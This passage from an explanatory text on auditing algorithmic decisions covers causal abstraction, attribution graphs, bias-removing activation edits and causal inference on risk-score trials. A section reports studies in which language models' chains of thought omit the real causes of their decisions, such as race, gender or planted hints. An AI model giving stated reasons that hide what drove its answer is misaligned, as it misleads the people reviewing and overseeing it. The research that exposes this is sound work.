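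Patching A shows that the neuron mattered, but not what procedure the network follows. Causal abstraction compares the network with a simpler algorithm that people can understand, and asks whether interventions on one have the same results as matching interventions on the other. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) offers the theory as a safeguard against "just-so" stories that have nothing to do with a model's internal workings. In the notation of Geiger and colleagues, with N for the network and H for the algorithm, the condition is

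```
τ( Run(N_i) ) = Run( H_ω(i) )
```

Here, i is an intervention on the network, ω(i) is the matching intervention on the algorithm, and τ translates the network's internal states into the algorithm's variables.

Two algorithms could describe the bank's network. A "combined" algorithm checks whether the foreign login and the spending occur together, stores the answer, and freezes the account if the answer is yes. A "login-first" algorithm stores whether there was a foreign login and then checks the spending. Both freeze the same accounts, so no test of inputs and outputs can distinguish them.

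An interchange intervention can distinguish the two algorithms. The analyst runs the network on two customers' records, copies A from one run into the other, and makes the corresponding swap in each algorithm. For example, the first customer spends heavily at home, and the second logs in from abroad but spends little. If the second customer's stored value goes into the first customer's run, the login-first algorithm has a foreign login and high spending, so it predicts a freeze. But the network receives A = 0, gives a score of 0.20 and leaves the account open. There are eight possible records and so 64 ordered pairs. If A is where the network stores its answer, the combined algorithm predicts the network's decision in all 64 pairs, and the login-first algorithm does so in 48. Researchers call the proportion of pairs predicted correctly interchange intervention accuracy.

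Real networks often spread a piece of information over many neurons. Distributed alignment search therefore learns a mapping between the network's activations and the algorithm's variables, usually by rotating the activations so that each variable lies along its own directions. The resulting accuracy is measured over many pairs of cases, so even if it is 95 per cent, a particular flag may be one of the exceptions. The tests should therefore include swaps with the flagged record itself.

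### Attribution graphs

An attribution graph shows which internal units were active for a single input and how much each contributed to the next, ending at the output. For the traveller, the arrows into the score would show contributions of 0.10 from the login, 0.10 from the spending, 0.05 from the change of address and 0.50 from A, on top of a constant 0.10. The login and the spending would each contribute 0.50 to A, and a constant would subtract 0.50. For large models, researchers often first replace parts of the network with more readable components called transcoders, and then drop the weakest arrows.

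The arrows describe small changes around one case, so they can mislead about larger changes. The graph correctly implies that the traveller would lose 0.50 through A without the login, and 0.50 without the spending. But without both, she would still lose only 0.50 through A, not 1.00. If the graph also relies on substitute components, some arrows may describe the substitutes better than the original model. The graph is most useful as a list of candidates for intervention.

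Yavuz describes an experiment by researchers at Goodfire, an interpretability company. They used an attribution graph to pick out 18 neurons in a language model that had answered a riddle about *The Lion King* with "Scar". When they removed those neurons, the model answered "Simba", and the probability of "Scar" was 0.24. Removing 18 random neurons from the same layers left it at 0.91. This was a suitable control, but according to Yavuz, the published account does not state how the researchers removed the neurons or why they chose 18.

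### Race and gender in hiring decisions

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, applied internal interventions to language models making hiring decisions. They gave the models real résumés, with names that signalled a Black or white, male or female candidate, and asked whether to invite the person to an interview. Swapping names in this way tests a model from outside. Every prompt included one of four instructions against discrimination, and the models showed almost no bias when the prompts were short and simple.

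The result changed when Karvonen and Marks added realistic details, such as the company's name, location and a description of its culture, or an instruction to accept only the top 10 per cent of candidates. Interview rates then differed by up to 12 percentage points, consistently favouring Black over white candidates and women over men. For one open model, Mistral Small 24B, the racial gap grew from 2 points to 11.

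To test whether the gap depended on the models' internal representation of race and gender, Karvonen and Marks edited the activations of four open models:

1. They ran each model on short invented scenarios, for decisions such as hiring and credit, in which only the person's demographic group varied. For each layer they calculated the average activations for each group.
2. They subtracted one group's average from the other's, rescaled the result, and obtained a direction u that separates the groups.
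3. They found the midpoint b between the two groups along that direction.
4. While the model read a résumé, they moved every activation v to the midpoint:

```
v′ = v − ( ⟨v, u⟩ − b ) u
```

The term ⟨v, u⟩ measures how far v lies along u. If one group averages 3 on this scale and the other averages 1, an activation at 2.7 moves to the midpoint, 2, and its components at right angles to u stay the same. They did this for race and gender together, at every layer and every position in the text.

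The edit reduced the gaps to less than 1 percentage point in most tests and less than 2.5 in all of them. In settings without bias, it changed average acceptance rates by at most 1.8 points. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by less than half a point for two of the models, but by 1.1 and 3.7 points for the other two. Because the edit reduced the gaps without changing much else, the results are good evidence that the gaps depended on these directions.

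In another test, Karvonen and Marks added an affiliation to anonymous résumés, either with a historically Black college (Howard or Morehouse) or with Georgetown or Emory. The models favoured candidates from the historically Black colleges. Swapping colleges cannot show that race was the reason, because colleges also differ in prestige and region. But the internal edit reduced this gap too, although its directions came from scenarios unrelated to colleges. Karvonen and Marks consider this their strongest evidence that the models were inferring race.

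It is not conclusive, because a direction that separates Black-sounding from white-sounding names may also carry whatever else the names suggest, such as social class. A direction found with one prompt also may not work with another. Karvonen and Marks cite earlier work by Nguyen and Tan, who used distributed alignment search to find and erase racial information in two smaller models. The bias fell by only about half, and the method did not transfer well to differently worded prompts. Directions found in an employer's model would need testing on the prompts the employer actually used.

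For one rejected applicant, a reviewer could run the same file with and without the edit. If the decision changes, the edited directions affected it. This shows what the model would have done with a neutral signal about race and gender, which is not quite the same as what it would have done with a candidate of another race. The reviewer also needs the model's weights, so Karvonen and Marks could test GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini only through their inputs and outputs.

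### Stated reasons that leave out the cause

Many language models write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Karvonen and Marks examined Claude 4 Sonnet's chains of thought in a setting where the model invited Black and female candidates 10 to 11 percentage points more often. For 63 résumés, changing only the demographic signal flipped the decision, yet none of the chains of thought for those résumés acknowledged race or gender. If the decisions were stable from run to run, the but-for test found a cause that the stated reasons omitted in all 63 cases.

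Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, turned this comparison into a general test. In one example, GPT-3.5 had to choose between a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman for a nursing job. It chose the woman in 74 per cent of 100 trials. When the genders were swapped and everything else stayed the same, it chose the older candidate, now a woman, in 70 per cent. Its explanations often cited age and skills but never gender.

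The test starts with a second language model that lists the concepts in a question, such as the candidates' ages or genders, and writes versions in which one concept is different or missing. Matton and colleagues then collected 50 answers to each version and calculated two numbers for every concept C in a question x:

```
CE(C) = average over edits x′ of   Σ_y P(y | x′) × log[ P(y | x′) / P(y | x) ]
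EE(C) = average over x and all x′ of   P(explanation cites C as an influence)
```

CE, the measured causal effect, is zero if editing the concept leaves the answers' probabilities unchanged, and it grows as the probabilities before and after the edit diverge. In the nursing example, editing gender raised the older candidate's chances from 26 to 70 per cent, so gender has a CE of about 0.42, but its EE is zero. The faithfulness score is the correlation between CE and EE across the concepts in a question. It is close to 1 if the explanations mostly cite the concepts with the largest effects.

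Matton and colleagues applied the test to 30 medical licensing questions. One described a 19-year-old woman who had collapsed at cheerleading practice, insisted that she was fat and refused hospital meals, and asked how to manage her condition in the long term. The results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet included these:

| Concept removed from the question | Measured effect (CE) | Rate of citation (EE) |
|---|---|---|
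| Her mental state on arrival | 0.32 | 0.00 |
| Her vital signs on arrival | 0.07 | 1.00 |
| Her refusal of further treatment | 0.10 | 0.96 |

A doctor who read the explanations would have checked the vital signs, but the patient's mental state had a much larger effect on the answer. Over all 30 questions, the scores were 0.50 for GPT-3.5, 0.34 for GPT-4o and 0.30 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with wide margins of error. On 30 questions designed to reveal social bias, the scores were 0.75 for GPT-3.5, 0.56 for GPT-4o and 0.62 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

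GPT-3.5, the oldest model, scored best on both tasks, but its errors may have been more harmful. On the social questions, its explanations more often left out the influence of a stereotype or other social bias. GPT-4o's explanations more often left out the influence of caution, where the model declined to choose between two people because the question mentioned their wealth or another social trait.

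A score for a single question is too uncertain to rely on heavily. One question described a rich man and a low-income man helping at a bake sale, and asked which was incompetent. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all three concepts in the question had a measured effect of 0.03, so there was almost no influence for the explanations to report correctly or incorrectly. The score was still 0.45, with a 90 per cent interval from −0.18 to 1.00, because the statistical method also uses information from the other questions. Each concept's effect and citation rate are more useful to a reviewer than the score.

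Matton and colleagues concede that the second model sometimes makes mistakes in its edits, and that their method can fail when concepts are correlated. If a patient's notes describe the same symptom twice, removing one mention may not change the answer, so the symptom will appear to have had no effect. The medical test also used exam questions, which are tidier than hospital records.

### Planting a cause and looking for it in the reasons

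In a simpler test, the tester adds a known cause to the input. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025), the tester asks a multiple-choice question, then asks it again with a line saying that a Stanford professor favours an option the model didn't choose, picked at random. If the model switches to that option, the tester checks whether its reasoning acknowledges the hint. A lender could do the same by adding a note to old loan files saying that the branch manager expects a refusal. Because a model may change its answer by chance, the tester should also repeat the question without the hint.

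*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) summarises a 2025 study in which Chen and others at Anthropic gave hints to models trained to reason at length, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. For some kinds of hint, the models acknowledged the hint's influence as little as 25 per cent of the time. Results also depend on which text the tester reads. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* reports a keyword analysis in which 87.5 per cent of the models' "thinking" texts acknowledged the hint, but only 28.6 per cent of the answers shown to users did. A reviewer who sees only the answers could therefore miss most of the acknowledgements.

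Other researchers have found reasoning models more faithful than ordinary ones. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes a comparison that found this for three reasoning models, but it used only hints that appeal to a model's tendency to agree with people. Most of the models in these tests now have successors, and faithfulness varies so much between models and tasks that a reviewer would have to test the version that made the decision.

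*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* raises the main objection to these tests, that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. Suppose the manager's note leads a model to examine an applicant's debts more closely, and those debts then lead it to refuse the loan. Reasoning that mentions only the debts is incomplete, but it correctly identifies a cause of the refusal. Reasoning can also mention the note when the note made no difference, so counting keywords can mislead in both directions.

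A tester can change the written steps to see whether they affect the answer. *Lie to Me* describes experiments on Claude models in which researchers cut the reasoning short, inserted mistakes into it or paraphrased it. If the answer stays the same when a crucial step is wrong, the model probably did not rely on that step. A model's activations can provide similar evidence. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* reports that another group used the activations of reasoning models to show that some had settled on an answer early and then kept writing out reasoning.

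### Judging the account instead of the mechanism

In *Follow the Norm*, Nguyen, Kok-Shun and colleagues (2026) argue that a model's written reasons can be worth auditing even if they do not describe its mechanism. They see accountability as a relationship in which an actor explains its conduct to others, who question and judge it. People judge officials by their stated reasons because nobody can observe officials' thoughts. Nguyen and colleagues propose treating an AI system the same way, as a "proxy actor", without claiming that it is morally or legally responsible.

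Their experiments give the idea some support. They fine-tuned three open models on everyday moral rules and on versions of those rules rewritten to favour self-interest. The models then faced dilemmas such as whether to reveal a secret or leak an unfair hiring decision. After training on the rewritten rules, the models tended to justify their choices by self-interest, such as avoiding bad consequences, while the original models cited safety and transparency. The stated reasons therefore reflected the training data to some degree. But instructions in the prompt could bring out or suppress the same pattern, so a reviewer would also need to see the prompt before attributing the reasons to training.

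A model's stated reasons are useful in a review because people can check their content. If the stated reason for refusing a loan is a missing payslip, and the payslip is in the file, the applicant has a good ground for complaint whatever happened inside the model. A lender that adopts the model's reasons as its own should also have to defend them. But a reviewer can rerun a model with one fact changed, which nobody can do with an official, so there is less excuse for stopping at a model's stated reasons than at an official's.

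The law may also require a reviewer to go further. Under *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, a company must explain the procedure it actually applied, so a plausible account that leaves out race would not be enough if race changed the decision.

### Several mechanisms can pass the same tests

A reviewer looking for the mechanism behind a decision may find several that fit. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) studied this problem in networks small enough to list and test vast numbers of possible explanations. One task was "exclusive or", which outputs 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. A shop might use it to flag orders where either the login or the delivery address is foreign, but not both. The network could check whether at least one is foreign and whether both are, then flag orders that pass only the first check. Or it could check separately for a foreign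 login with a domestic address and a domestic login with a foreign address. Both procedures flag the same orders but use different steps.

In one network with two hidden layers of three neurons, Méloux and colleagues found 85 different parts that each reproduced the task perfectly. Each part had on average about 536 interpretations that fitted its activations, for a total of more than 45,000 explanations. They also started from two candidate algorithms and looked for places where the network might carry them out. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm. As they widened the networks from two to five neurons per layer, the median number of explanations found by the first method grew from 38 to 910,000. Training one network on several tasks reduced the number but did not solve the problem of multiple explanations.

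*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) raised a more fundamental objection to causal abstraction. It proved that any algorithm that solves a task matches any network that solves it, under fairly mild assumptions, if the translation between activations and variables can be arbitrarily complex. One assumption is that different inputs always produce different internal states. Each state then contains all the information in the input, so a flexible enough translation can compute any variable from it and write back a state that gives the required output, which means the translation performs the computation that the analyst attributes to the network.

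Sutter and colleagues demonstrated this with a task in which a language model has to complete a sentence such as "Kristi gave it to" with the name of the other person mentioned earlier. With a complicated translation, untrained language models matched the proposed algorithm perfectly, although they could not do the task. The simple rotations that researchers normally use approached a perfect match only in a fully trained model. But there is evidence that networks store some information in ways that rotations cannot capture, and Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how complicated a translation to allow.

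In larger models, Yavuz found a milder form of the same problem. In the two-step questions, some of the 12 neurons were often enough to change the answer. Two groups with no neuron in common could each change it alone in 3 of 10 questions for one model, 7 of 10 for another and 7 of 8 for the third. This was more common when the model's confidence in its answer was lower (13 of 15 cases) than when it was higher (4 of 13). Yavuz calls this finding exploratory because he chose the dividing line between lower and higher confidence after seeing some of the results. If it also holds for models that score people, the borderline cases that people are most likely to dispute will have the most alternative explanations.

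### Replies, and what a reviewer can still conclude

One reply is that an explanation need not be unique to be useful. Méloux and colleagues describe this pragmatic view, under which an explanation need only predict the model's behaviour or help people control it. They point out that classical mechanics has two formulations that describe the world differently but make the same predictions. This view works well for an engineer who wants to remove a bias, but less well for a customer who wants to know the steps that led a bank to refuse her.

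A second reply concerns generalisation. Sutter and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem shows only that a perfect translation exists, not that anyone could learn it from limited data or that it would work for new inputs. Geiger and colleagues also recommend discussing these issues in connection with generalisation and prediction. An explanation that predicts the effects of interventions on new kinds of cases has passed a harder test than one that fits the cases used to find it. However, Sutter and colleagues evaluated their untrained models on examples that were not used to train the translation, so testing an explanation on a few held-out examples of the same kind is not enough.

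Large models may also be less ambiguous than toy networks. Méloux and colleagues accept this possibility, but think that those who rely on it should demonstrate it. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) recommends matching each claim to the kind of causal evidence behind it, and *Position* (2026) calls on researchers to disclose the assumptions that their causal claims need.

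The easiest claim to defend in a review is that a particular edit changed a particular output. Anyone with the model can repeat the edit, and the result does not depend on how the analyst interprets the neurons. If an applicant's rejection becomes an invitation when an edit neutralises the model's directions for race and gender, those directions mattered to her rejection, even if many different algorithms could describe how. The claim that the model followed one specific procedure needs much more support, including a simple mapping between the model's neurons and the procedure's steps, fixed in advance, and a search for other procedures that pass the same tests.

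If a developer edits one internal signal and the output doesn't change, the model may still have used that information, because another signal can carry it too. A failed edit is therefore weaker evidence than a successful one. Suppose the bank's network has another neuron, B, that always duplicates A, and the last term of the score is 0.50 × max(A, B). Overwriting either neuron alone leaves the traveller's score at 0.85, but overwriting both lowers it to 0.35. Yavuz cites earlier studies in which parts of a language model took over when researchers disabled others.

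## Measuring what the flag changed

Rerunning the bank's model can show that the login and the spending triggered the freeze, but not whether the freeze harmed the traveller or whether an analyst working without a score would have stopped her payments anyway. Those questions concern what people did after the flag, which nobody can rerun. Statisticians answer them for groups of cases first, then work out how much the group result implies about one person.

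Y(1) is a customer's outcome with the flag, and Y(0) is her outcome without it. Only one of these occurs, so the analyst has to estimate the other from other cases. Ordinary unflagged cases are a poor comparison because the model rated them less risky.

### Randomising who sees the score

The most reliable comparison cases come from random assignment. An organisation computes the score in every case but shows it to the decision-maker in only a random half. The two halves are then alike on average in everything else, including facts nobody recorded, so any difference too large for chance comes from showing the score. A person still decides every case, so such a trial is possible even where the law forbids automatic decisions.

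*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes a trial of this kind in Dane County, Wisconsin. At a first hearing, a judge decides whether to release an arrestee on a signed promise to return, called a signature bond, or to require cash bail. A tool called the Public Safety Assessment uses age and criminal history to score the risk that the arrestee will miss a court date or commit a new crime, and a formula turns the scores into a recommendation. Clerks prepared the scores for every case but gave them to the judge only if the case number was even. The trial covered 1,891 cases in its first year.

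On average, the scores changed almost nothing. The judge required cash bail in 25.2 per cent of cases without them and 25.6 per cent with them, and the share of arrestees who missed a court date was 29.3 per cent without and 29.7 per cent with. Yet the judge did respond to the tool. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, found that the judge's decision matched the recommendation about 5.6 percentage points more often when the judge could see it. Their counts allow a comparison by recommendation:

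| Recommendation | Cash bail when the judge did not see it | Cash bail when the judge saw it |
|---|---|---|
| Cash bail | 43% of 344 cases | 52% of 335 cases |
| Signature bond | 15% of 599 cases | 11% of 613 cases |

The top row comes closest to measuring the effect of a flag. Seeing a recommendation for cash bail raised the rate of cash bail by about 8 points, though the margin of error is nearly as large. Seeing a recommendation for a signature bond lowered it by about 3 points, and because that recommendation was more common, the two shifts roughly cancelled out in the overall rate. An auditor who checked only that rate would have concluded that the judge ignored the tool.

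### Outcomes that the decision hides

An auditor cannot tell whether the judge's decisions got better without knowing how many arrestees paid bail unnecessarily. The records don't contain this number, because nobody sees what those arrestees would have done on a signature bond. Lenders have the same problem, since a refused applicant never gets the chance to repay, and so do banks, since freezing an account can prevent the fraud that would have justified the freeze. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. Studying only the released arrestees or the open accounts does not solve it, because those are the cases that looked safe.

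Ben-Michael and colleagues show that random provision of the score gets round part of the problem. Let D be 1 if the judge requires cash bail, and let Y₀ be 1 if the arrestee would miss court after release on a signature bond. Then

```
P(D = 1, Y₀ = 0) = P(Y₀ = 0) − P(D = 0, Y₀ = 0)
```

The left side is the share of arrestees who paid bail unnecessarily, which nobody can observe. The last term is the share who got a signature bond and came back, which the court records. P(Y₀ = 0) is unknown, but the lottery makes it the same in both groups apart from chance, so it drops out when the analyst subtracts one group's equation from the other's.

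In the counts that Imai and colleagues published, 51.64 per cent of arrestees got a signature bond and returned to court when the judge had no scores, compared with 51.05 per cent when the judge had them. Showing the scores therefore raised unnecessary bail by an estimated 0.59 percentage points. It also raised the share who got a signature bond and missed court by 0.19 points. Mistaken decisions rose by 0.78 points in total, which is far too small a change to distinguish from chance. Ben-Michael and colleagues likewise found no improvement in the judge's accuracy. They also bounded how the recommendations would have performed without a judge, and concluded that following them automatically would have produced more mistakes, especially unnecessary bail.

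The subtraction works only if the scores affect arrestees solely through the judge's decision. If the judge told an arrestee that a computer had scored him as likely to flee, the remark could change his behaviour, and P(Y₀ = 0) would then differ between the two groups.

### Two trials in child protection

Another solution is to use an outcome that someone else records for everyone. Child-protection agencies learn most about the families they investigate, so their files are a poor measure of what happened to the rest. Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, used hospital records from across Colorado, which cover children whether or not a social worker visited them.

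The trial took place in one large county between November 2020 and March 2022. Teams of social workers decide which reported families to investigate. They could consult a risk score for a random set of households, which included about half of the 4,681 children in the trial. The score, from 1 to 20, predicted the risk of removal into foster care within two years. Teams wrote down the score in at least 73 per cent of the cases where they could see it. The trial therefore measures the effect of having access to the score, which is probably smaller than the effect of reading it.

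Hospital admissions for injury were 21 per cent lower among children whose teams had access to the score, at about 0.13 per child against 0.17. If the score had no effect, chance would produce a difference at least this large about one time in 15. A combined index of six kinds of hospital visit was 0.05 standard deviations lower, and the equivalent probability was about one in 22. In a January 2025 version of the paper, Grimon and Mills estimated a 29 per cent reduction in injury admissions, so the size of the effect is less certain than its direction, which is itself not certain.

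The teams investigated more of the children who were coming to harm and fewer of those in better health. The overall rate of investigation did not change, and the teams did not investigate high-scoring children more often. A reviewer who measured the tool's influence by how closely decisions followed the scores would therefore have missed this shift. Notes from the meetings suggest that, with the score, the teams no longer had to search through a family's history and instead discussed what had changed at home.

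Trials like this also assume that showing the score in one case doesn't affect other cases. An agency can visit only so many families, so investigating one child's case may prevent it from investigating another's in the comparison group, which would exaggerate the benefit. Grimon and Mills checked whether outcomes in the comparison group were worse on days when teams saw more scores. They found no evidence of this, but their estimates were too imprecise to rule it out.

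Similar tools can affect decisions differently. Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo (2026), in *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, randomised supervisors' access to a risk score for 4,752 child referrals in Northampton County. Access increased foster-care placements and services for the children with the highest scores, and later reports of maltreatment fell. These reports are harder to interpret than hospital admissions, because teachers and neighbours have less reason to report concerns about a child's home once the child is in foster care.

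### Cases on either side of the threshold

Few organisations run a lottery, but most have a threshold. A patient who scores 0.61 sets off an alert and one who scores 0.59 does not, though the two are almost equally ill. A regression discontinuity design compares such patients and treats any sudden jump in outcomes at the threshold as the effect of crossing it:

```
effect at the threshold = (average outcome just above) − (average outcome just below)
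```

The comparison has to stay close to the threshold. Suppose that without alerts a patient's risk of dying is one fifth of the score, and that an alert lowers it by 2 percentage points. At the threshold of 0.60, the death rate drops from 12 to 10 per cent. But a hospital that compares everyone between 0.50 and 0.60 with everyone between 0.60 and 0.70 will find a death rate of about 11 per cent in both groups, because the patients above the threshold are sicker, which hides the benefit. Analysts therefore fit a separate line on each side and measure the gap between the lines at the threshold. Widening the band of scores gives them more patients to study but makes the answer depend more on the shape of the lines.

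*Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* applies this design to hospital patients around a threshold of 65 on a deterioration score. Patients above the threshold had significantly fewer escalations of care, such as transfers to intensive care, but not significantly fewer deaths. The estimates showed a benefit for every width of band around the threshold, though the confidence intervals for the wider bands included zero. The alert came with a new routine in which doctors and nurses discussed the patient together, so the estimates measure the combined effect of the score, the alert and the routine, not the effect of the score alone.

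Comparing cases just above and just below the threshold is valid only if nothing else that affects the outcome changes there and nobody steers cases across it. If a nurse who wants a doctor's attention keeps retaking a patient's pulse until the score reaches 0.60, the patients just above the line will differ from those just below in ways that the nurse noticed but the score does not reflect. An unusually large number of cases just above the threshold is a warning sign of such steering.

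The design fails for the frozen account because the bank's formula has only eight possible scores, and the nearest on either side of the 0.60 threshold are 0.55 and 0.80. Customers at 0.55 have a foreign login and a new address, while those at 0.80 have a foreign login and high spending, so the two groups are too different for a fair comparison. Even with a finer score, the comparison would measure the effect of freezes only for customers near the threshold, and the traveller scored 0.85.

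### Adjusting for what the records contain

Where there is neither a lottery nor a usable threshold, analysts compare flagged and unflagged cases that match on the recorded confounders. With c for each combination of those confounders, the average effect is

```
effect = Σ_c P(c) × [ P(Y = 1 | F = 1, c) − P(Y = 1 | F = 0, c) ]
```

This adjustment assumes that, among cases with the same c, no unrecorded factor affects both the flag and the outcome. It also requires both flagged and unflagged cases for every c. That condition often fails because a fixed formula and threshold completely determine the flag, so the bank freezes either every account or none among customers with the same inputs. Adjustment can work only where something else caused similar cases to be treated differently, such as some doctors never opening their alerts.

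*The rate of acute kidney injury (AKI) alert detection* examined how outcomes varied with the share of alerts that doctors opened. Once doctors had opened at least 10 per cent of the alerts, opening more was associated with less worsening of the injury over 14 days (odds ratio 0.43). After adjustment for recorded differences, the odds ratio was 0.75 (confidence interval 0.51 to 1.09), so most of the apparent benefit disappeared and the rest could be chance. Doctors who open their alerts may also be more attentive in ways that are not recorded.

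Hospitals often compare the periods before and after they switch on a model. *Systematic review and longitudinal analysis of implementing Artificial Intelligence* describes a study by Winslow and others, who ran a model silently for ten months and, after a two-month introduction, ran it with alerts for ten more. Deaths fell significantly among patients whose scores were high enough for an alert, but they also fell among patients whose scores were too low. This suggests that staff training or extra attention to deterioration explains at least part of the improvement.

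Analysts can subtract the change in an unaffected group from the change in the alerted group, a method called difference-in-differences. This method assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the alerts. *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions*, a review, gives an example in which a simple before-and-after comparison showed fewer deaths, but the difference-in-differences estimate was too imprecise to rule out no effect. Randomised studies of hospital alerts have also had mixed results. In one, monitoring for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, shortened hospital stays and reduced deaths, while another found no material effect on the sepsis outcomes it measured. A reviewer therefore cannot assume that an alert helps because a similar one did elsewhere.

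### From an average to one person

A customer who missed her rent while her account was frozen wants to know whether the freeze was to blame in her case. The probability of necessity (PN) is the chance that she would have paid without the freeze, given that the bank did freeze her account and she did miss the rent:

```
PN = P( Y(0) = 0 | F = 1, Y = 1 )
```

Let p1 be the share of frozen customers who miss their rent and p0 the share among comparable customers whose accounts stayed open. Tian and Pearl (2000), in *Probabilities of Causation*, prove that if the flag is unconfounded, then

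```
max( 0, (p1 − p0) / p1 )  ≤  PN  ≤  min( 1, (1 − p0) / p1 )
```

Without further assumptions, no analysis of the same data can narrow this range.

Suppose 30 per cent of customers whose accounts were frozen missed their rent, against 10 per cent of comparable customers whose accounts were not. Of every 100 frozen customers, 30 missed their rent and 10 would have missed it without the freeze. Even if all 10 are among the 30, the freeze caused the other 20 to miss it. The probability of necessity is therefore at least 20/30, or 0.67, which meets a "more likely than not" standard.

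The upper bound is 1, because the 10 who would have missed their rent anyway might all be among the 70 who paid. It drops below 1 only when the two rates add up to more than 100 per cent. If 60 per cent missed their rent with the freeze and 50 per cent would have missed it without, only 50 customers in 100 would have paid without the freeze. The freeze could therefore have caused at most 50 of the 60 missed payments, and the upper bound is 0.83.

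Now suppose the rates are 18 and 10 per cent. The lower bound is 8/18, or 0.44, and the upper bound is 1. The "more likely than not" threshold of 0.5 lies inside that range, so the data do not show whether the standard is met.

### When the relative risk is below two

The relative risk is p1 divided by p0, which is 3 in the first case and 1.8 in the second. The lower bound on the probability of causation is 1 minus the inverse of the relative risk, so it exceeds one half exactly when the relative risk exceeds two. Courts have often used a relative risk of two as the threshold for responsibility, and Tian and Pearl call this test conservative as long as there is no confounding. *From Statistical Evidence to Evidence of Causality* (2013) warns against inferring that a relative risk below two puts the probability of causation below one half.

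The inference fails because a freeze can also prevent missed rent, for instance by stopping a thief from emptying the account. If q is the share of frozen customers whom the freeze saved in this way, then

```
PN = (p1 − p0 + q) / p1
```

If the freezes saved 8 customers in 100 from missing a payment, they must have caused 16 missed payments, because the total still rose from 10 to 18. The freeze would then be responsible for 16 of the 18 missed payments, or 89 per cent. At these rates, the probability of necessity exceeds one half whenever q exceeds 1 per cent. A bank that defends its freezes by showing how many customers they saved from missing rent therefore strengthens the case of customers who missed rent because of a freeze.

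Monotonicity is the assumption that the flag never prevents the harm. It makes q zero, so the probability of necessity equals its lower bound. This changes little in the first case, since 0.67 already met the standard. In the second case it favours the bank, because it reduces a range of 0.44 to 1 to the single value 0.44, which fails the standard. The bank should have to give evidence for the assumption, which may be difficult for a freeze meant to stop theft.

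Monotonicity is more believable for the judge in Dane County, since a recommendation for cash bail would rarely make a judge more lenient. If an arrestee had to pay bail after the judge saw such a recommendation, the rates of 52 and 43 per cent imply a probability of at least 0.16 that the judge would otherwise have chosen a signature bond. Under monotonicity the probability is exactly 0.16, so in most such cases the judge would have required bail anyway.

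Sampling error adds to the uncertainty. If the rates of 30 and 10 per cent come from 200 frozen and 200 comparable customers, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the relative risk runs from about 1.9 to 4.8. *Causality and Association* (2007) reports an argument that the lower end of this interval should exceed two. These data would not meet that threshold, but the same rates with 2,000 customers in each group would, because the interval would narrow to about 2.6 to 3.5.

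### Who counts as comparable

The bounds also depend on the group the customer belongs to. Suppose the rates of 18 and 10 per cent describe a population in which half the customers have savings. Among those with savings, 6 per cent miss their rent whether or not there is a freeze. Among the others, 30 per cent miss it with a freeze and 14 per cent without one. A customer with no savings then has a lower bound of 0.53 and meets the standard, while one with savings has a lower bound of zero. Each side has an incentive to propose the grouping that suits it, so a reviewer should decide which characteristics are relevant before calculating any rates.

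If flagged and unflagged customers differ in unrecorded ways, the simple bounds no longer hold. Tian and Pearl show that combining a randomised trial with ordinary records can still narrow the range. In their hypothetical lawsuit, 16 in 1,000 trial patients die with a drug and 14 in 1,000 die without it. Outside the trial, half the patients choose the drug. Of these, 2 in 1,000 die, compared with 28 in 1,000 of the patients who choose not to take it.

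Among 1,000 patients who chose the drug and 1,000 who refused it, the trial results imply that 28 would die if nobody took it. Since 28 of the patients who refused it did die, none of those who chose it would have died without it. Two of the patients who chose the drug died, so the drug caused both deaths and the probability of necessity is 1. The simple lower bound from the trial alone is only 0.125.

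Tian and Pearl acknowledge that they contrived these numbers, and the conclusion is very sensitive to small changes in them. If the trial had found 15 deaths per 1,000 without the drug instead of 14, the lower bound would fall from 1 to 0. The method also needs both sets of data to describe the same population.

*Probabilities of Causation in Nondeterministic Causal Models* (Watson and Beckers, 2026) allows for a limited amount of confounding. The analyst states how far any hidden factor could shift a person's chance of treatment, and the bounds widen as that limit rises. Watson and Beckers tested this on a model fitted to data from a job-search programme. The hidden factor in the model shifted the chance of treatment by about 1.25 percentage points at most, and the bounds were about 40 per cent narrower than with no limit on confounding. But if the analyst sets the limit too low, the true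 value may lie outside the bounds, so Watson and Beckers recommend reporting results for a range of limits.

### Outcomes that are partly luck

So far we have assumed that each customer either would or would not have missed her rent without the freeze, though nobody knows which. Watson and Beckers also consider outcomes that still depend partly on chance once every cause is fixed. Suppose a freeze raises every customer's risk of missing her rent from 10 to 18 per cent. If a customer missed her rent after a freeze, her risk without it would still have been 10 per cent, so the probability of necessity is 0.90.

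In this setting they replace monotonicity with the weaker assumption that the treatment never lowers anyone's risk. For rates of 18 and 10 per cent, their formula gives a range from 0.44 to 0.94, so even ruling out a protective effect on any customer no longer settles the case in the bank's favour.

A court should be wary of the higher figures. If a freeze left everyone's risk at exactly 10 per cent, the same reasoning would still give a probability of necessity of 0.90, because it would give a harmed customer a 90 per cent chance of avoiding the harm without the freeze. Watson and Beckers recognise that chance alone can produce apparent harm from an ineffective treatment, and suggest using that amount of apparent harm as a baseline. A reviewer has to compare p1 with p0 first, because harm should not be attributed to a flag that does not change the risk.

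Analysts can get a single figure instead of a range by simulating the case in a complete causal model, as Urbaniak and colleagues do. But *The Probability of Causation* (2017) argues that statistical evidence can at best provide a range, so a reviewer who receives a single figure should ask which assumptions narrowed the range to that figure.

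## Dividing responsibility when several parties contributed

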